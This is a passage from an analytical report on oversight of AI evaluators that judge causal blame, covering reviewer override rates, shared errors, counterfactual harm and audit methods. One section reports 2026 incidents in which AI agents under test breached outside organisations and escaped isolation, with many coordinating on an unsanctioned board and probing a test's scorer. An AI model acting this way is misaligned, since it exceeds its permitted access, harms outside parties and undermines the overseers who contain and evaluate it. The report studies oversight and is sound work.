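A reviewer can override a correct verdict because it looks wrong. For the server that crashes only when both programs download, an evaluator with the crash records would recommend restricting Program B. An engineer who restricts Program A instead, because it broke a rule, will prevent fewer crashes. But she may know something the evaluator doesn't, for example that customers depend on B's downloads. A high override rate therefore doesn't prove that reviewers are doing badly. Overrides do leave a record that the company can check.

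A reviewer can also accept a wrong verdict because it matches her own bias. Suppose an employee who had to approve 400 deletions an hour let a bad one through, and an evaluator trained on human ratings names the employee as the main cause of the loss. A reviewer who would blame a driver for a crash he couldn't avoid will see nothing odd in this. In the records, the reviewer's agreement looks the same as her agreement with a correct verdict. The employee has a reason to object, so a company that lets people appeal verdicts will learn about some errors that its reviewers miss.

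Finally, a company can read too much into agreement. Suppose the evaluator and the reviewer each get 80 per cent of yes-or-no verdicts right. Their mistakes might all be independent, or an irrelevant broken rule might mislead both in 15 per cent of cases, with independent mistakes in the rest.

| | Independent mistakes | Shared error in 15 per cent of cases |
|---|---|---|
| How often they agree | 68% | 91% |
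| How often the agreed verdict is right | 94% | 83% |

With the shared error, the reviewer's agreement raises the chance that a verdict is right from 80 to only 83 per cent. Yet the evaluator and reviewer agree more often, so a company that measured quality by agreement would prefer the evaluator with the shared error. Training an evaluator on human ratings makes shared errors more likely, and so does choosing the evaluator that reviewers agree with most.

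### When advice makes an expert worse

Straitouri, Thejaswi and Gomez Rodriguez (2024), in *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets*, offer a way to measure part of this problem. They study systems that help an expert to classify something, such as a picture, by giving her a shortlist from which she must choose. The list may save her from a mistake, or it may leave out the right answer. They apply the counterfactual comparative account to her decision, so the system causes harm when she would have been right alone but is wrong with the list:

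harm = max(0, right alone − right with the list)

Each term is 1 if she is right and 0 if she is wrong. Nobody can observe the same decision both with and without the list, so the researchers assume that a shorter list never turns a right choice into a wrong one, provided it still contains the right answer. Harm then occurs exactly when she would be right without the list and the list omits the right answer. A company can count these cases from her unaided decisions, before anyone uses the system. The formula from Richens and colleagues starts from the decision she made with the system, so a company would have to deploy the system before it could apply the formula.

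For example, suppose an expert gets 80 of 100 cases right on her own. The list would omit the right answer in 6 of those 80, and would include it in 15 of the 20 that she got wrong. The harm is 6 per cent if we assume that a list containing the right answer never leads her to get a case wrong that she would have got right alone. But nobody can test an assumption about what one person would have done on one occasion. We can test a weaker assumption in an experiment, that shorter lists containing the right answer make people right at least as often on average. Under that assumption the harm is between 6 and 21 per cent, because she might also go wrong on as many as 15 cases that she would have got right alone, even though the list contains the answer.

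The researchers used noisy pictures from 16 categories, with 32,431 judgments that 145 people made alone and 194,407 that 2,751 people made with lists of options. Every system that left out options caused some harm. The systems that made people most accurate exceeded a harm limit of 1 per cent, so a company that maximised average accuracy would accept more mistakes caused by the system. The researchers treated all mistakes as equally bad and used only one set of pictures, and they say others should test the trade-off between accuracy and harm in fields such as medical diagnosis.

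A reviewer who can override an evaluator may still abandon a correct verdict after seeing the evaluator's. To measure how often this happens, a company could ask for her verdict on a sample of cases before showing her the evaluator's, then count how often she switched from right to wrong. Comparing the accuracy of reviewers who see the evaluator's verdicts with that of reviewers who don't would not be enough, because it gives only the net effect. If accuracy rose from 80 to 85 per cent, reviewers might have corrected five verdicts in a hundred and spoiled none, or corrected fifteen and spoiled ten.

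The count would leave out errors that she and the evaluator share. If a badly tied knot would have misled her anyway, an evaluator that makes the same mistake has not made her judgment worse. Counting errors also requires knowing the correct answers. Developers can sometimes test whether a server would have stayed up by running it again without the download, but no experiment will show how much blame an employee deserves.

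### Two accounts of the 2026 incidents

In the summer of 2026, AI developers disclosed that agents under test had broken into real systems. Anthropic announced on 30 July that three of its models had breached three organisations. Anadolu Agency (2026) reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* that the breaches happened during misconfigured evaluations dating back to April, and that a malicious software package from one model ran on 15 systems.

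Also in July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking ability. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. METR judged that the agents were mainly trying to understand how the test's scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers.

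Anthropic's account, as Anadolu reported it, emphasises the misconfigured tests over the models' choices. METR's account emphasises what the agents were trying to do over the failure to isolate them. The accounts don't contradict each other, because they describe different incidents and METR had set out to study the agents. But such a breach would normally need both causes. Agents that kept to their task would not have attacked an outside company even from a badly sealed test, and a well-sealed test would probably have contained agents that tried to get out.

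Each of these also breaks a norm, since tests should be sealed and agents should follow their instructions, so the norm effect doesn't clearly favour either as the main cause. Someone who runs tests can fix the seal, and someone who trains models can try to change what they do when a test is open. In the closest story in Carro and Lagnado's studies, an AI chooses to hack after its developer skipped the safety tests, and participants rated the AI and the developer about equally as causes. An evaluator that had to name one main cause would leave out the other, but one that reported dependence separately could list both.

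### Measuring the mismatch

An overseer could start with cases that differ only in which rule, if any, the agent breaks. The company takes a real record, such as the one of the deleted folder, and writes three versions of it. In the first the agent breaks no rule, in the second it breaks a rule meant to prevent such losses, and in the third it breaks an unrelated rule, such as one about how to name files. The evaluator judges each version in a separate run, and each reviewer sees only one version, so that nobody notices what has changed. Breaking the unrelated rule should not affect causal ratings, and the table shows what the company should expect if it does.

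| | Reviewers' ratings don't change | Reviewers' ratings rise |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluator's ratings don't change | The rule misleads neither | Reviewers may override correct verdicts |
| Evaluator's ratings rise | Reviewers may catch the evaluator's mistakes | Both make the same mistake, so their agreement means little |

The same method works for other details that ought not to matter. The company could change whether the agent is a person or an AI, or whether the report describes the AI system as one component or two. Carro and Lagnado's results suggest that both changes would shift people's ratings. The company could also write two reports of the same incident, one opening with the faulty test and the other with the agent's choice, and see whether the evaluator or the reviewers change their verdict.

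The company should also measure agreement factor by factor, as Nie and colleagues did for language models, because opposite mistakes can cancel out in an overall score. It should compare how much each factor changes the evaluator's ratings with how much it changes the reviewers' ratings, separately for cases where an outcome needed several events and cases where any one of them was enough.

Override rates are informative only if someone also checks the verdicts that reviewers accepted. Suppose reviewers override 50 of an evaluator's 1,000 verdicts, and an audit finds that 30 of the overridden verdicts were correct. The auditors then check a random 95 of the 950 accepted verdicts and find 10 wrong. This implies that reviewers accepted about 100 wrong verdicts, more than three times the number of correct ones they rejected. Where possible, auditors should test whether the outcome depended on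 the action by restoring the system to its earlier state and running the alternative, because auditors who only read the record may share the reviewers' bias.

The company could also measure how much the reviewers contribute. *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (Douer and Meyer, 2019) defines a person's measured responsibility as the average share of the outcome that she alone contributed. By this measure, a reviewer who approves everything contributes nothing, even if she feels responsible or the company holds her responsible. Asking reviewers for their own verdicts before they see the evaluator's would show what they could contribute, but it may change how they judge, just as the order of the questions changed people's judgments in the billiard-ball experiments.

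*The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) shows that people who observe an AI system's decisions can narrow its beliefs about harm to a range but generally can't determine them exactly, even if the system correctly predicts the effects of each action. Suppose 95 per cent of customers would keep their service if an agent left a server alone, and 90 per cent would keep it if the agent restarted the server. The restart would harm only 5 per cent of customers if everyone who would have lost service anyway still lost it. It would harm 10 per cent if all of those people kept their service and the restart cut off others instead. An evaluator that approved the restart could have expected either amount of harm. The company should therefore have the evaluator state which customers it expects to lose service with and without the restart, and compare those predictions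 with what happens when the company runs the alternative.
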